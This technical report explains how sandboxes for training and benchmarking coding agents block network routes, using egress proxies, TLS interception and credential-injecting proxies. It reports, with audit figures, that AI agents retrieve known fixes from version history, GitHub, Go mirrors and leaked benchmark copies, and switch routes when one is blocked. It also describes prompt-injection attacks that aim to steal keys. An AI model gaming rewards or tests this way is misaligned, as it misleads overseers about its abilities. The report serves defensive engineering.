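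Arctic-SWE's network rules also block the metadata service, and a probe tests the block whenever a sandbox starts. The probe tries to connect to three metadata addresses, one of them on IPv6. If any address responds, the rules are not in force, and the rollout fails immediately, before the agent can exploit the gap.

Getting no reply from those addresses is weaker evidence that the block works. A machine outside the cloud has no metadata service, and a low hop limit can keep containers from reaching the service, so the probe could pass while the public internet was open. Trying to connect to an ordinary public server would test that directly. Which metadata addresses matter also depends on the platform. METR blocks an additional one that Amazon's managed Kubernetes service uses to give credentials to individual pods.

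A good test also confirms that permitted traffic gets through, since a sandbox with a broken network would pass a test that only checked for blocked connections. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the documentation for an open-source sandbox manager, includes an example with a script that tests both blocked and permitted traffic.

### Answers already in the sandbox

A network block cannot hide answers already on the disk. Many of Arctic-SWE's task images contained the project's full version history, including the fix. Liu and colleagues trained one model without removing that history. At step 10 of training, about 5% of rollouts used a command to look past the starting version, and by step 200, 99% did. The shortcut raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

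Snowflake now deletes the later history when it prepares a sandbox. The cleanup tolerates errors so that a slow deletion does not end a rollout, but this also means it can fail unnoticed. In an earlier run, the cleanup was missing for 240 steps. The researchers discovered this by checking whether any branches or links to remote copies remained, rather than whether the cleanup commands had reported success.

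With both routes open, a larger model succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks. An audit found that it cheated in 19 of them. It used the version history in 17 and the network in 7, with some overlap. With both routes closed, the model succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, and the audit found no cheating. The test was small, and because it changed both protections together, it does not isolate the effect of the network block. Engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, identified the same two routes and closed both.

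### What the block costs

In tests that created one sandbox at a time, adding both guards raised Sandman's median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Creating 10,000 sandboxes in a burst took 315 seconds with the guards and 237 to 282 seconds without them. The delay probably matters little during the agent's work, because waiting for the agents' sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time in the training steps that Amazon traced. Waiting for fresh grading sandboxes took 4.5% to 6.8%.

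The block has a larger effect on grading. Amazon tested 500 reference patches from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and the verdicts on 15 changed as the researchers varied eight conditions. Eleven were the network cases mentioned earlier, and processor limits accounted for the other four.

Snowflake found nine tasks in the same benchmark that it could not grade offline because their tests contact live websites, for example to upload a file or check a link. Each task had been solved in runs with network access but timed out in every offline rollout, so difficulty alone could not explain the failures. Snowflake dropped these nine tasks and eight others with unrelated defects. Counting the nine as failures would have understated every model's score by up to 1.8 percentage points.

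In training, a task that always fails offline mostly wastes computing time, since a group of equal rewards teaches the model nothing.

A block that covers only some sandboxes is more harmful than one that covers all of them. Suppose a model makes eight correct attempts at a task whose tests need the internet. Six go to grading sandboxes with the block and fail, while the other two go to sandboxes without it and pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two passing attempts receive an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six receive about −0.58. Training then favors whatever distinguished those two attempts, although all eight were equally good. A fault like Sandman's misleading label could therefore corrupt rewards even if no agent tried to use the internet.

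Before training, Sandman checks that each task's reference patch passes grading and an empty patch fails under the job's own conditions. The check takes between 0.06 and 0.14 sandbox-hours per task and removes tasks that the block has made impossible. Removing these tasks can also leave the model with less training on network code, since four of Snowflake's nine tasks came from Requests, a Python library for making web requests.

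*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei training framework that keeps more of these tasks by packing the software needed for grading into each task's image. Across 50 pairs of runs, the median grading time was 3.8 seconds with the packed software and 2.7 seconds without it. Du and colleagues accept the delay because the results no longer depend on an outside server.

For SWE-bench Pro, Snowflake blocks the network while the agent works but provides a proxy during grading for projects that need to fetch their dependencies. The agent's patch also runs during grading, so an overly permissive proxy could let it download a newer release of the project and pass the tests with somebody else's fix.

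### Where to enforce the block

Sandman enforces its rules inside the pod, so it works even though the service's account on the wider cluster can create and delete pods but not network policies. The agent would defeat the rules if it gained the privilege to administer the pod's network, for instance through a mistake in the container's settings. The provider must also install the rules separately in every pod, which is how the six labeled pods ended up without them.

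LEGO-RL puts its firewall in a privileged sidecar, a container that runs beside the agent's container for the life of the sandbox. The sidecar can change the rules between phases, blocking access while the agent works and restoring it later if necessary. Before deploying their defenses, the researchers recorded agents downloading the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%. OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox platform, uses a similar sidecar that shares the sandbox's network and needs about 1% of a processor core and 50 megabytes of memory.

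A sidecar keeps running alongside the agent, and an attacker who takes it over can rewrite the rules. Sandman's init containers are less exposed to attack because they exit before the agent starts. The agent could also bypass the sidecar's restrictions if its own container had the privilege to change the shared network.

Arctic-SWE and METR enforce their rules in the cluster network, outside the pod, so the rules would still apply to an agent that gained full control of its pod's network settings. They fail if an attacker gains control of the node or of the account that manages the cluster's network rules. METR uses Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes that filters traffic in each node's kernel. Cilium's *Threat Model* treats every kind of attack as possible once someone has root on the node, including by escaping a container. Cilium also warns that a program with direct access to the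 node's own network can bypass some of the controls even without root.

A kernel exploit that gives an agent in an ordinary container root on the node can defeat all these arrangements, because the same kernel runs the sandbox and enforces the rules. METR's standard setting has this weakness unless the operator or the task specifies stronger isolation. Its strict setting uses gVisor or a virtual machine. METR also offers virtual machines with network rules enforced outside the machine, so an agent that takes over the guest kernel still cannot loosen them.

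Even with this isolation, METR warns, an agent permitted to reach a package index may be able to upload data to it.

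## Rules for each request: the Avalon-M1 egress proxy

Blocking all network access rules out the tasks that need it. General Reasoning kept many of those tasks when it trained Avalon-M1, a system in which up to nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter model work as a team. Its egress proxy allows or blocks each request separately, so an agent can download a library from a site but not the task's answer from the same site.

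The training used 147 environments, each a set of tasks with the software that runs and scores them. The engineers turned off the network where they could and relied on the proxy's rules in the other environments.

### From version history to the network

Zarov and colleagues began by removing answers from the sandboxes. Several coding environments included the project's full version history, which contained the fix. The engineers rebuilt these repositories so that an agent could not reach any commit (a saved version of the project) made after the task's starting point.

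The agents then turned to the network. An audit after this cleanup found the 24 of 66 sessions, described earlier, that fetched an answer from GitHub. The sessions were attempts at OpenSWE tasks. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes OpenSWE as 45,320 runnable environments from about 12,800 repositories. The average score across all 66 sessions was about 0.24, almost five times the 0.05 average for sessions that didn't fetch an answer.

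In SWE-rebench V2, another public collection of repair tasks, 11 of the 19 full rewards in an audit came from network fetches. Agents did use this route, but both samples are too small to estimate how often they used it over the whole run.

Most leaks at General Reasoning did not involve the network. Sixty environments gave the agent part of the reference answer, usually in the feedback on a failed attempt. Another category covered 14 environments where agents could recover solutions from files, version history, upstream repositories or registries. Of these sources, a proxy can help only with upstream repositories and registries.

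Agents also switch from the network to local sources. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reproduces a session in which an agent remembered that the video software FFmpeg had already fixed its bug, and tried to download the newer code. It had no network access, so it searched the local repository for later commits, found none, and worked out a fix from the code it had. The paper also cites earlier findings that disabling the network does not eliminate this behavior, while prompts that name the forbidden routes reduce it.

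### How the rules work

Each sandbox has its own ordered list of access rules. A rule allows or denies requests based on the host (the name of the site), the path, and the HTTP method, such as GET to read something or POST to send data. Presets, which are ready-made rules for common sources, come after the rules written for the task. General Reasoning has presets for PyPI, Ubuntu packages, npm, Go modules, Rust packages and compilers, and the servers that deliver Hugging Face's files. A default deny at the end blocks everything else.

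Because the list is ordered, a deny rule near the top overrides an allow rule further down. In Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, by contrast, a deny rule overrides an allow rule from any source, according to Docker's *Local policy*. This prevents the common mistake of accidentally cancelling a prohibition by placing a broad permission above it. An ordered list is more flexible, because a developer could allow one library from the company that owns the task's project and then deny everything else the company publishes. Docker's system would block that library too.

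Matching on the path lets General Reasoning allow some material on a site and block the rest, which DeepSeek's address filters cannot do. For example, General Reasoning's machine-learning environments allow PyPI and model downloads but block Hugging Face datasets, which might include the grading data.

Commercial sandboxes offer similar rules. NVIDIA's version also checks which program is making the connection, so a rule can let only the package installer reach a site. This check would add little in General Reasoning's sandboxes, where the agent has root and can replace almost any program. The example in Azure's *Control egress* allows every host under github.com. That may suit ordinary development, but in a repair task it would let the agent query GitHub's API for the fix.

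When General Reasoning's proxy refuses a request, it returns the HTTP status code 403 (Forbidden) with the reason, so the tool fails immediately. If a firewall silently dropped the traffic, an installer could wait until it timed out, using up part of the rollout. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, also describes returning explicit feedback for blocked operations so that the agent can carry on without the forbidden access. A detailed reason could also help an agent work out which routes remain open, but neither report measures this.

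The proxy also has a log-only mode, which records the requests that a set of rules would have refused but lets them through. A developer can use it to test new rules on real rollouts and find out, for instance, that an installer needs a second host. Zarov and colleagues list false positives among the main lessons of their security work. During the test, the model can still reach the answers, so the rewards from those rollouts need an audit.

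### Reading an encrypted request

Package installers and browsers mostly use HTTPS, which encrypts each request with a protocol called TLS. To use HTTPS through an ordinary proxy, a program first requests a tunnel to a particular host and port. The proxy then passes encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it, so it can enforce a rule about the host but not about the request's path or method.

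General Reasoning's proxy checks each request inside the tunnel. Zarov and colleagues do not describe the mechanism, but the documentation of mitmproxy, an open-source interception proxy, explains how this is usually done. On the web, a site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organization that the visitor's software trusts. An interception proxy acts as a certificate authority of its own. When a package installer requests a file, the exchange goes as follows:

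1. The installer connects to the proxy and asks for a tunnel to the registry.
2. The proxy replies that the tunnel is open, although it has not yet contacted the registry.
3. The installer starts the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption, and names the host it wants.
4. The proxy pauses this handshake, makes its own encrypted connection to the registry and reads the registry's certificate.
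5. The proxy creates a new certificate with the same host names, signs it with its own key and presents it to the installer.
6. The installer accepts the certificate, because the sandbox trusts the proxy's authority, and sends its request.
7. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the rules. It either refuses the request or encrypts it again and forwards it to the registry.

This creates two encrypted connections, and the proxy can read the traffic that passes between them. The installer can no longer see the registry's real certificate, so the proxy has to verify it instead. The proxy also has to check the host named in the decrypted request, which may differ from the one named when the tunnel opened.

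The sandbox needs a copy of the proxy's public certificate for step 6 to work. One copy may not be enough, because programs keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives separate instructions for several Linux systems, Java and Firefox. Coder's *TLS Interception* describes a tool that uses environment variables to point programs to the certificate without changing the system's list. If a developer forgets to add the certificate to Java's list, Python installs will succeed while Java builds fail, and the failures may look like the agent's mistakes.

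An agent with root can delete the certificate or change these settings, but it gains nothing, because its programs would then reject the proxy's certificates and the network has no other route out. The authority's private signing key is far more sensitive and must stay outside the sandbox. Docker warns that attackers who compromise such an authority could intercept data or impersonate a trusted service. Mitmproxy creates a different authority for each installation to limit the damage from a stolen key.

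Interception doesn't work with programs that use certificate pinning. Such a program accepts only particular certificates for a site, so it rejects the proxy's substitute even if the rest of the sandbox trusts it. The simplest remedy is to exempt that site from interception, but the proxy can then apply only host-level rules to it. If the site holds both the dependencies and the answer, the developer must allow both, block both, or replace the program. Interception also complicates access to services that require a client certificate, because the proxy makes the connection and therefore needs the client's certificate and private key.

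HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, runs over UDP instead of TCP, and a proxy built for ordinary HTTPS may not handle it. The setup in a guide from the sandbox provider Freestyle rejects this traffic so that programs fall back to a form of HTTPS the proxy can inspect. Docker's sandboxes block UDP by default.

Interception also lets the proxy read passwords, cookies and the full contents of messages, as Freestyle's guide warns. In a training system, those messages may include private source code, and careless logging would create a second copy of all this material. If a program encrypts a file itself before sending it, however, the proxy can read the request but not the file's contents.

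### Changing the rules when the agent starts

A single set of rules for the whole rollout is often too strict for setup or too loose for the agent. Engineers at Poolside, which develops coding models, had this problem when they tried to block github.com, because setup and grading still needed the site to install dependencies (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*).

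General Reasoning lets an environment change a sandbox's rules while the sandbox is running. Setup runs under one list, which might allow it to clone repositories. The environment switches to a stricter list before the agent's first command.

If the proxy applied the new list only to new requests, connections it had approved under the setup rules could keep delivering data after the agent started work. For example, a setup script might start cloning a large repository in the background and exit before the download finishes. The rest of the repository, possibly including the fix, would then arrive while the agent was working. Some connections also carry a continuous stream after a single opening request, so the proxy would have no later request to check.

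The proxy therefore closes every connection opened under the old rules, including tunnels still waiting for a reply from outside. The command that changes the rules returns only after the new list is in force and the old connections are gone. The environment waits for the command to return, so the agent never works with setup permissions. Closing the connections makes any unfinished download fail, so setup has to finish its downloads before it requests the change. Files setup has already saved stay on the disk, so General Reasoning still has to rebuild the repositories.

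Some environments need wider access again for grading. Any program the agent left running in the sandbox could then use that access. A fresh grading sandbox, like Amazon's, does not contain those programs.

### A Go repair task

The Go programming language is an example of how a package registry can expose an answer. Go distributes libraries as modules, and a module's name usually includes the address of its source repository. By default, the go command downloads modules through a public mirror that Google runs at proxy.golang.org. Many Go projects cannot be built without their dependencies, so allowing the mirror looks harmless.

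Suppose the task is to repair a bug in an invented project, github.com/acme/router, starting from the version before the fix. The project's tests need a text-processing library, golang.org/x/text. Another user, jdoe, has a fork, or separate copy, of the router repository.

Besides numbered releases, the mirror serves individual commits. Go's module reference calls the name for such a commit a pseudo-version, such as v1.4.3-0.20260312094500-9f8e7d6c5b4a. The first part places the commit just after release 1.4.2, the second gives its date and time, and the last is the start of its hash. The commit must belong to the history of one of the repository's branches or tags, so a fix qualifies as soon as the project merges it, even before a release includes it. An agent does not need to know the hash, because the go command can translate a branch name into the pseudo-version of the branch's latest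 commit.

A developer could easily miss this exposure, since Go's list of a module's available versions includes only tagged releases. Deleting the repository would not reliably end the exposure because, according to Go's page about the mirror, the mirror is meant to keep modules available even after their owners delete them.

Zarov and colleagues found that the mirror served later commits of the projects in SWE-rebench V2's Go tasks, and that forks under other owners' names carried the same tags. Their rules deny every module path of the task's repository and its forks, and only then apply the Go preset. For the router, a short list might look like this:

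| Rule | Action | Method | Host | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Any | proxy.golang.org | `/github.com/acme/router/*` |
| 2 | Deny | Any | proxy.golang.org | `/github.com/jdoe/router/*` |
| 3 | Deny | Any | proxy.golang.org | `/cached-only/*` |
| 4 | Allow | GET | proxy.golang.org | `/*` |
| 5 | Allow | GET | sum.golang.org | `/*` |
| 6 | Deny | Any | Any | Any |

Rule 3 is needed because the mirror also serves its stored modules from a second set of addresses, which the first two rules do not cover. Rules 4 and 5 replace the Go preset. The host in rule 5 is Go's checksum database, where the go command looks up the hash of any module the project has not used before. Without rule 5, adding a new library would fail under Go's default settings even though the download succeeded.

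The proxy would decide four requests from the agent as follows:

| Request | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `GET proxy.golang.org/golang.org/x/text/@v/v0.3.2.zip` | 4 | Allowed; the tests need this library |
| `GET proxy.golang.org/github.com/acme/router/@v/v1.4.3-0.20260312094500-9f8e7d6c5b4a.zip` | 1 | Denied; this is the router after the fix |
| `GET proxy.golang.org/github.com/jdoe/router/@v/v1.4.3.zip` | 2 | Denied; the fork's release also contains the fix |
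| `GET github.com/acme/router/pull/812.diff` | 6 | Denied; no rule allows GitHub |

The three requests to the mirror have the same host, port and method, and differ only in the path. If rule 4 came first, it would match all three, and the agent could download the repaired source code from either owner.

From its second major version, a Go module adds a suffix such as `/v2` to its name, and one repository can contain several modules in different directories. The asterisk in rule 1 covers both cases if it also matches further slashes. Without the slash before the asterisk, the rule would also block unrelated modules, such as router-tools. Go also replaces each capital letter in a request with an exclamation mark and the lowercase letter. If the owner's name were Acme, the request would contain `!acme`, and a rule for `Acme` would never match.

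Forks are the hardest part of the list to complete. A popular project may have thousands of them, and someone may have published a copy under a different name. A developer could instead allow only the modules the project already depends on, which would exclude unknown copies but also prevent the agent from choosing a new library.

Denying the whole repository usually has little effect on the agent's work because the agent already has the source code. It can cause problems when one module in the repository depends on a published version of another. In that case, setup can download the required version before the switch, and the go command will then use the stored copy without contacting the mirror.

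Returning 403 for a refusal also suits Go. If the go command has a comma-separated list of sources, it tries the next one only after a 404 or 410, which mean the module isn't there, so a 403 stops it. The agent can change this setting, but rule 6 would still block a direct download from the repository.

Even this list does not prevent every data leak. It blocks uploads to the mirror, but a GET request can carry information in its path, and the mirror may pass that information on when it fetches missing modules from other sites.

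Other registries need equivalent rules. A rule for PyPI has to cover the package files as well as the index. At Poolside, an agent repairing the astronomy library Astropy tried to download a different release of Astropy to read the file it was working on. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists package archives, issue trackers, code changes and web pages among the sources agents search for existing fixes.

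### Cursor's experiment

Zarov and colleagues do not report how the scores changed after they introduced the new rules, but Cursor provides a before-and-after comparison. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. An AI agent read the task and the full record of each attempt, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and decided whether the model had retrieved a known answer. It found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

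In 57% of attempts, the model found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history. One agent found online a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and reference patch.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again under stricter conditions. It replaced each project's history with a single commit until grading and denied network access by default, with a proxy that allowed access only to certain package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

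The loss for Opus 4.8 is smaller than one might expect from the audit. If the audited attempts were the ones behind the 87.1% score, those that retrieved a fix account for about 55 of the 87 points, but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14. Apparently, the model either could solve many of these tasks without the published answer or found the answer through a route that was still open. Jain describes the registry restriction as a best-effort control, and a registry can hold a later release of the project being repaired.

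Because Cursor closed both routes together, its results do not show how much of the fall came from the network. The audit suggests that Opus 4.8 relied mostly on the web. But an agent that loses one route may use the other, so the 57% and 9% cannot be used to divide up the 14 points. In Snowflake's smaller test, the model used the version history much more often than the network. Separating the effects would take four sets of runs: both routes open, only the history closed, only the network closed, and both closed.

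Some of the loss may also be because the agents could no longer read documentation. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt too, since agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Open access can change which model appears better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% under the original conditions, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting scored 76.3%. Under the strict conditions, Opus 4.6 led 76.1% to 71.6%. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at its two highest.

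### Blocking known sites and permitting research

Blocking known sites is less reliable than default deny because the same answer may be available in many places. Poolside became suspicious when a training run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had been reading the fixes in the version history. After the engineers removed them, agents looked on GitHub. When the engineers blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Not all of these attempts succeeded, and Adams and colleagues still found the GitHub block effective for the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing agents to contact only the server that runs the model.

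The main objection to such strict rules is that real programmers look things up. Adams and colleagues argue that web search is an essential skill and that a benchmark without it would no longer resemble the work they want to measure. One task they studied requires a YouTube video. Jain agrees that some tests should leave the network open, provided the people running them decide what the score should measure.

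This is a good argument for access to documentation, libraries and solutions to similar problems, but a weaker one for access to the fix itself. An unsolved bug has no accepted fix to find, so a model that has learned to search for one has learned a habit that will not help. The habit is useful when another team has already repaired the bug, and then a good programmer should find that repair. A benchmark built from old bugs makes this case look far more common than it is. General Reasoning's approach fits this distinction fairly well, since it blocks the project's own later versions and can leave other sources open.

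Rules about hosts and paths cannot settle every case. In one of Poolside's examples, an agent working on a graphics task found smallpt, a small published program that solves a similar problem, on its author's website. The agent drew on the program but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues could not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a normal part of engineering. The request passing through a proxy would be the same whether the agent meant to learn from the page or copy it.

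Developers therefore combine network rules with instructions and audits. Poolside added a sentence to its prompts forbidding online solutions to the specific task, which reduced cheating in early tests but did not end it. IQuest Research, the developer of IQuest-Q1, checks commands before they run and later reviews the recorded attempts with fixed rules and a language model. It excludes confirmed cheating from training and uses the cases it finds to write new blocking rules. A check on commands can miss a download hidden inside a program the agent has written, but the request would still pass through a proxy. The later review can catch an answer obtained through a permitted site, but Adams and colleagues warn that their automated judges detect only known kinds of cheating.

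## Keeping keys out of the sandbox: credential-injecting proxies

The rules in General Reasoning's proxy determine which requests may leave a sandbox. Some requests, such as those to a private repository or a paid service, also need a key. A proxy that decrypts requests can add the key outside the sandbox.

Most credential-injecting proxy products serve deployed agents, which work for customers, rather than agents in training. Their documentation reliably describes how the products are supposed to work, but it contains almost no attack tests or latency figures.

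### Cloudflare's outbound handlers

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a feature that the internet infrastructure company released in April 2026 for its hosted sandboxes. A customer writes a short JavaScript function, called a handler, for each outside host that needs special treatment. The handler runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside its virtual machine. When code in the sandbox contacts a private code server, the request takes this route:

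1. The code sends an ordinary HTTPS request without a key.
2. Cloudflare's software intercepts the request, decrypts it and passes it to the handler for that host.
3. The handler checks the request against any conditions the customer has written.
4. The handler copies the request, adds the secret to a header (one of the labeled fields that accompany a web request) and sends it to the server over a new encrypted connection.
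5. The reply returns to the sandbox through the same software.

Cloudflare's sample code for GitHub puts the secret in an `x-auth-token` header. GitHub's API takes it in the `Authorization` header, so a working handler would set that one instead. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) adds that when a customer replaces a secret, every later request uses the new one without a sandbox restart.

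Handlers can also restrict requests. One of Cloudflare's examples allows GET requests and refuses all others, logging each refusal. Another lets a sandbox contact GitHub and npm during setup, then blocks all web traffic. When the customer changes a handler, existing connections stay open and later requests on them go to the new handler. Requests already in progress continue, so Cloudflare's switch is less strict than General Reasoning's, which cuts off unfinished downloads.

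Cloudflare compares its approach with two older ones. An ordinary API token in an environment variable is the simplest, but anything in the sandbox can leak it. A workload identity token proves which program is running, and the program can exchange it for a short-lived access token. But many outside services don't accept workload identities, so the operator has to build the exchange. A proxy avoids this because it can send each service the kind of key that service already accepts.

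### Ways to supply a credential

Adding a header requires nothing from the program in the sandbox. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a similar product from LangChain, an agent-development company. A customer can, for instance, write a rule that adds an OpenAI key to every request for OpenAI's API. However, some programs won't start unless the expected environment variable contains a key.

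A placeholder like V7's solves this, because the program can send it as if it were the key. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the company's agent program, Hermes, uses an open-source proxy on the host machine to swap placeholders for real keys. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes the same technique in the company's sandbox software, OpenShell. OpenShell can replace placeholders in headers and web addresses and, with an extra setting, in message bodies. It rejects requests that contain unknown or expired placeholders.

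Adding a header and replacing a placeholder can have different results when an agent uses somebody else's key. Text planted by an attacker might give the agent a key to the attacker's account at a permitted service and tell it to upload files there. A proxy that always sets the header would overwrite that key, and the files would go to the company's account. A proxy that only looks for placeholders would find none and might forward the request unchanged, so it needs another rule to remove or reject keys that come from the sandbox. OpenShell's router for model calls removes them, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026).

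Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, never receive the secret key. The client uses the key to sign each request and sends only the signature. If the sandbox has only a placeholder, it computes the wrong signature, and the proxy can't fix it by swapping the placeholder for the real key. OpenShell's proxy signs the request again with the real key. Nous Research's Hermes can't do this, so if the operator uses Amazon keys, the real ones stay in the sandbox. Hermes displays a warning but lets the proxy start. OpenAI advises customers of its hosted sandboxes to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the signed operation.

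A proxy can also exchange an identity for a short-lived token. OpenShell's gateway, the service that manages its credentials, uses its own identity to request temporary credentials from Amazon with a particular role's permissions. LangSmith's proxy can call a customer-run web service that returns the headers to add. The proxy reuses the headers for a set time and blocks the request if the service fails. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so that a tool can reject any action that is not allowed for both. This addresses the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own broader rights on a user's behalf.

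Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposed giving short-lived, narrow credentials to the agents themselves. A thief could use a stolen credential until it expired, whereas a token kept at the proxy cannot be stolen from the sandbox.

The products also differ in what they do when a credential is unavailable. Agent Proxy, from the secrets-management company Infisical, forwards the agent's request unchanged. The service will usually refuse it, and the agent may see only a login error.

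| Product | What the sandbox sends | Where a key applies | If a credential is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare handlers | An ordinary request | Wherever the customer's code permits | The customer's code decides |
| Infisical Agent Proxy | An ordinary request or a placeholder | Hosts assigned to that agent | Forwards the request without it |
| LangSmith Auth Proxy (Loganathan) | An ordinary request | Chosen hosts and paths | Blocks the request if the customer's token service fails |
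| Hermes with iron-proxy (Nous Research) | A placeholder | Chosen hosts | By default, no sandbox starts while the proxy is down |
| OpenShell (NVIDIA) | A placeholder | Chosen hosts, ports and paths | Blocks the request |

### Anthropic's hosted agents

Anthropic redesigned its own service to keep keys away from agents. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version in which the harness, session log and sandbox shared one container with the credentials. An attacker who planted text in something the agent read only had to get the agent to look at its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions.

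Anthropic considered giving the agent tokens with narrower permissions, but objected that this relies on assumptions about what the model can't do with a limited token, which weaken as models improve. It instead put the tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them. The objection is a good reason not to rely on narrow permissions alone, but it applies to a proxy too. If the proxy lets the agent use a broad token, a more capable model can also find more ways to misuse that access, so narrow permissions are useful wherever the token is stored.

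The new design handles credentials in two ways. For Git, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, then sets up the connection so later transfers work without the agent handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how this setup hides the token from other code in the sandbox. Git normally stores a remote repository's address in a plain text file, so an agent could read any token included in that address.

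For other tools, Anthropic stores the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. The harness calls a separate proxy with a token that identifies the session, and the proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and contacts the tool. The harness never has the credential, so a flaw in the harness cannot expose it directly.

Anthropic later extended the vaults to command-line programs. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key at the network boundary, but only in requests to domains the customer allows. Customers can also choose an unrestricted setting, but Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network rules are then the only limit on where the key can go. If those rules allow the whole internet, an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

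The redesign reduced the median wait for a session's first output by about 60%, because the model could start without waiting for a container. Separating the parts therefore does not have to make a service slower, but the 60% figure does not measure the delay that the credential proxy adds.

### How the proxy knows who is calling

A proxy that serves many sandboxes must identify which one sent a request before it can choose a key. One option is to use the connection itself, as Cloudflare's software does. It runs beside the sandbox and passes the connected sandbox's identifier to the handler, which can use it to look up a key that belongs to that sandbox alone. The sandbox sends no proof of identity, so the agent has nothing to copy or forge.

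*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, describes a design that gives each agent its own proxy instead. A sidecar in the agent's pod holds the keys and listens on a local address that only that pod can reach. This makes each agent easy to identify but puts copies of the keys on many machines. In an ordinary pod, the agent and the sidecar also share a kernel, so an agent that escapes its container might reach the keys.

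A proxy on a separate machine usually needs a token to identify the agent. With Infisical's Agent Proxy, each request carries a short-lived token. The proxy queries Infisical's server for the services that agent may use, then fetches the keys under its own identity. The agent has permission to use a key through the proxy but not to read it. An attacker who steals the agent's token can use it only to send requests through the proxy, which the operator can keep on a private network. Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy in favor of Agent Vault, though existing setups still work.

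Hermes creates one placeholder token for each real key and uses it in all its sandboxes, so the token identifies the key but not the sandbox. That may be enough for one person's agents, but a proxy could not use the token to give two sandboxes different rights to the same key.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further with a research prototype that keeps keys in a local program called a broker. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so a process cannot claim to be another. It then issues permission for one kind of action within one session. Each request made under that permission must include a new sequence number, a one-time random value and a recent timestamp, so a copy of an earlier request won't work.

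### One GitHub token, three arrangements

Suppose a company called Acme has a GitHub account for its agents, with a token that can read and change 40 private repositories. An agent needs to read one of them, acme/router. In the setup OpenAI documents for its hosted sandboxes, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains a placeholder. If the agent prints the variable, it sees only the placeholder. When the agent sends the placeholder to GitHub's API in a header, the proxy replaces it with the real token.

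OpenAI's customers set one list of hosts that the sandbox can contact and another of hosts that can receive the secret. Both lists must include GitHub's API for the request to work. A package registry might be only on the first list, so the agent can download packages from it but cannot send it the real token.

Now suppose an attacker gains control of everything that runs in the sandbox. The damage depends on where Acme keeps the token and when the proxy adds it:

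| Attacker's action | Token in the sandbox | Proxy adds it to every GitHub request | Proxy adds it only to reads of acme/router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the token and use it elsewhere | Yes | No | No |
| Keep access after the sandbox stops | Yes, until the token expires or Acme revokes it | Possibly, by using the account to create a new key | No |
| Read the other 39 repositories | Yes | Yes | No |
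| Change code in any of the 40 repositories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read acme/router | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish what it reads | Yes, through GitHub or another open route | Yes, through GitHub or another open route | Only through another open route |

Moving the token to the proxy prevents the attacker from stealing it, but does little to limit what the attacker can do while the sandbox is running. Restricting which requests receive the token helps more during that time.

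Many products limit a key only by host. OpenAI's list, for example, takes host names without paths. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial with a small working example, warns that any call to an allowed host receives the credential, whatever its path or method. Loganathan's sample rule for GitHub limits the path to `/repos/*` and `/user`, but `/repos/*` covers every repository the token can access.

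Acme might try to enforce reading by allowing only GET requests, but Git does not follow that division. To copy a repository over HTTPS, Git first sends a GET request for a list of versions, then normally a POST request that specifies which data it wants. A rule that allows only GET would therefore block the copy. GitHub's GraphQL interface has the opposite problem, because reads and writes both go to one address as POST requests. A suitable list for Acme would be:

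| Action | Method | Host | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and add the token | GET | api.github.com | `/repos/acme/router/*` |
| Allow and add the token | GET | github.com | `/acme/router.git/info/refs` |
| Allow and add the token | POST | github.com | `/acme/router.git/git-upload-pack` |
| Deny | Any | Any | Any |

Despite its name, `git-upload-pack` sends data from the server to the client. Uploading changes uses a different path, `git-receive-pack`, which the last rule blocks.

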